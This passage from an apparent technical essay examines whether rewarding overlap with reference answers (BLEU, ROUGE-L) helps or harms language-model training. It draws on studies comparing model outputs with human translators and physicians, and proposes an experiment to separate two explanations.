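| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 | 670 |

Gemini ranked first on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at the time, yet the policy learned almost nothing from its references, most likely because they were too long. Training cut the policy's answers off at 512 tokens, shorter than a typical Gemini reference, so the brevity penalty would have reduced nearly every score. References from the other four authors produced nearly identical results, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is far weaker than Claude.

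The correlation between an author's agreement with users and the trained policy's performance was 0.34, which Chang and colleagues call moderately strong. But with only five pairs of numbers, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance more than half the time even if the two were unrelated. The 0.5-billion-parameter model would have been the most informative author to include, because its references agreed with users so poorly, but Chang and colleagues didn't train a policy on its references.

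In the same paper, a policy slightly outscored the model that wrote its references, though Chang and colleagues don't comment on it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 40.1 on these benchmarks, and the policy trained on its references averaged 41.9 with the same grader. The policy was ahead on MT-Bench (68.7 against 65.7) and on the harder set of user questions (11.9 against 5.8), but a point behind on each of the other two benchmarks. This was a single run, so the safest conclusion is that the policy caught up with Llama.

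The policy probably had more ability than its references showed. The developer's own tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B reached 51.2, so the pretrained model could support a much higher score. This fits the explanation for weak-to-strong generalisation. But Claude's references led to almost the same score as Llama's, so something other than the quality of the references' author seems to have limited these runs, possibly the BLEU reward or the small number of prompts.

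### Human translators

Researchers have compared human references with model output for longest in translation. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) had people rate German translations of 1,997 English news sentences on a scale from 0 to 100, with three ratings per sentence. The standard human reference scored 85.3, and a second, which they commissioned from ten professional linguists, scored 86.7. Three machine translation systems scored 84.5, 86.1 and 87.8, so the best system scored above both human references. The paper doesn't draw this comparison, and the differences are small, but the ratings come from the same procedure and sentences.

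Of these three systems, the one that people rated lowest got the highest BLEU score against the standard reference, 39.4, and the one they rated highest got 37.9. Freitag and colleagues attribute this to the style of human translators, who tend to follow the word order of the source. They asked linguists to paraphrase the standard reference as much as possible without changing its meaning. Against the paraphrases, the systems scored 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9, in the same order as the human ratings.

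People rated these paraphrases lower than the original reference (81.8 against 85.3), perhaps partly because a free translation is harder to check against its source. So a reference that people rate lower can still be better for ranking answers. One reason is that a good translation shares different words with the paraphrases than with the standard references. For the system that won the 2019 competition, the most common four-token match with the standard references was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, while the most common matches with the paraphrases were names and facts, such as the strength of an earthquake.

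Their data also support the reply about many authors. Choosing the best-rated of four versions of each sentence (the two references and a paraphrase of each) produced a set rated 95.3, far above any single version. This overstates the gain because they used the same ratings to select the sentences and to score them, so ratings that were too high by chance inflated the result. But it suggests that different authors fail on different sentences. To benefit from this, a developer needs some way to tell which version is best.

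Xu and colleagues used two large learned metrics, neither of which used a reference, to rate human translations from the FLORES-200 collection alongside translations by GPT-4 and by ALMA, their own 13-billion-parameter model. For translation into English, one metric scored ALMA above the human reference on 73% of sentences and the other on 60%.

This finding is weaker than it looks. FLORES consists of English texts that professionals translated into other languages, so when a model translates into English, the reference is the original text and the source contains any mistakes the translator made. The paper's main example of a bad reference appears to be such a case. The English sentence says "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", where the CEP is Haiti's electoral council and Martelly was the country's president. The Chinese version says he was selected for the council for the fifth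 time. GPT-4 and ALMA translate that mistake faithfully, and Xu and colleagues count the original as the flawed version.

Translation out of English is a fairer test of human translators. In that direction, the references scored slightly higher on average than GPT-4 on both metrics, although GPT-4 scored higher on 49% of sentences by one metric and 38% by the other. On separate test sets from translation competitions, GPT-4 scored slightly higher than the human translations out of English on both metrics, by 83.83 to 83.47 on one of them. The evidence suggests that GPT-4 and human translators are roughly equal on average, and that a model could improve on many individual references.

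Their training method treats the human reference as only one candidate. For each source sentence, the translation with the highest average score among the three becomes the preferred one, y_w, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected one, y_l. The human reference was the preferred translation in only 17% to 27% of cases, depending on the language. The model then minimises

loss = −log σ( β × [ log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) ] ) − log π(y_w | x)

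where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is 0.1. The first term widens the gap between the two translations, and the second is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred one.

In translation from English, the average score on one metric rose from 82.66 to 85.74, above GPT-4's 83.83, although GPT-4 had written many of the training translations. Fine-tuning on the preferred translations alone gave 82.42. A policy can thus surpass each translator it learned from, at least by this metric, if training shows which translator did better on each sentence and which translations to avoid. But the same metrics were used to choose the training data and grade the result, and in translation into English the policy scored slightly below GPT-4.

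Four bilingual raters scored 400 Chinese-to-English translations from 0 to 6, and the average rose from 4.86 for the starting model to 5.16 after training. The raters saw no human translations, so this doesn't show that the model beats a translator. BLEU fell from 31.47 to 27.72 for English to German and from 39.84 to 34.06 for English to Chinese. The ratings and these BLEU scores cover different language directions, but if the translations out of English improved too, a BLEU reward would have pushed the policy away from that improvement.

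### Doctors' answers

In 2025, OpenAI made a similar comparison in medicine with HealthBench, its benchmark of 5,000 conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than those written by physicians. Physicians had been able to improve the answers of older models from September 2024.

A newer version, HealthBench Professional, covers consultations, medical documentation and research. In 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported a score of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians. Physicians scored 43.7 with unlimited time and web access. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* lists other models:

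| Author of the answers | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. Long answers may also have an advantage, since a model that mentions many points can meet more criteria than a busy doctor who writes three sentences. But the questions may work against the models, because about a third come from sessions in which doctors tried to find the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would.

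If the results are roughly right, rewarding similarity to one physician's answer may make a strong model's answers worse. The benchmark still relies on physicians' judgement of what a good answer needs, and physicians as a group can evidently set a standard that their own written answers don't meet. Their knowledge may therefore be more useful for training a strong model as grading criteria than as reference answers.

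### Why overlap rewards helped some models and harmed others

The ceiling argument suggests that an overlap reward may help a policy that is weaker than its references and harm one that is stronger. This could explain the conflicting results on overlap scores. Chang and colleagues avoided models that their developers had already tuned, and rewarding BLEU improved all three policies. Li and colleagues started from tuned models, and rewarding ROUGE-L made both worse. This explanation is an inference from separate studies, none of which tested it.

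The ratings in Li and colleagues' study allow a partial check. Nobody rated the references themselves, but the ratings of a model fine-tuned on them give a rough idea of their quality. The table shows GPT-4's ratings for each set of questions, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Policy and questions | Before training | Fine-tuned on references | ROUGE-L reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Reddit | 3.90 | 2.19 | 3.66 |
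| 3B, LongForm | 2.88 | 2.21 | 2.69 |
| 3B, Alpaca | 3.75 | 3.32 | 3.51 |
| 1.5B, Reddit | 3.61 | 2.18 | 2.66 |
| 1.5B, LongForm | 2.26 | 2.15 | 1.98 |
| 1.5B, Alpaca | 3.44 | 3.33 | 3.04 |

The two models started 0.3 to 0.6 apart, and fine-tuning brought them to within 0.06 of each other on every set, which suggests that the references determined where they ended up. As this explanation requires, both models started above their final level on all three sets. The largest fall under ROUGE-L came on the Reddit questions, where the smaller model had started far above that level.

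A pull towards the references wouldn't explain some other details. The larger model started further above the references than the smaller one on every set, yet it lost less. On two sets, the smaller model ended below the fine-tuned one.

The results for tuned Llama-3.1-8B in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* are a bigger problem. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's references improved the model, so it could learn something from them, but a BLEU reward based on references also written by GPT-4o-mini made the tuned model worse. In the same study, BLEU greatly improved two Qwen models that hadn't been tuned.

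A second explanation fits this case better. A model that hasn't learned to follow instructions makes gross errors, such as answering a different question, and an overlap score detects them. A tuned model's answers differ mainly in wording and finer details of content, and an overlap score ranks such answers badly however good the reference is. Both explanations may be true, and weak references may have added to the damage in the study by Li and colleagues.

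One experiment could separate them. Researchers would take the untuned and tuned versions of the same model and collect references of similar length from three authors, one weaker than both versions, one between them and one stronger than both. To confirm that order, raters who didn't know the source would rate the references and both versions' answers to the same prompts before training. Researchers would then train each version separately on each author's references with the same overlap reward, and the same raters would judge the results.

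If the result depends on relative strength, the tuned model should improve with the strongest author and get worse with the other two. If the problem is that overlap scores can't rank good answers, the tuned model should stall or get worse with all three. Three repetitions of each combination would take 18 runs. This is feasible for small models, since all the training for *BLEUBERI*, including exploratory runs, took 1,357 GPU hours.
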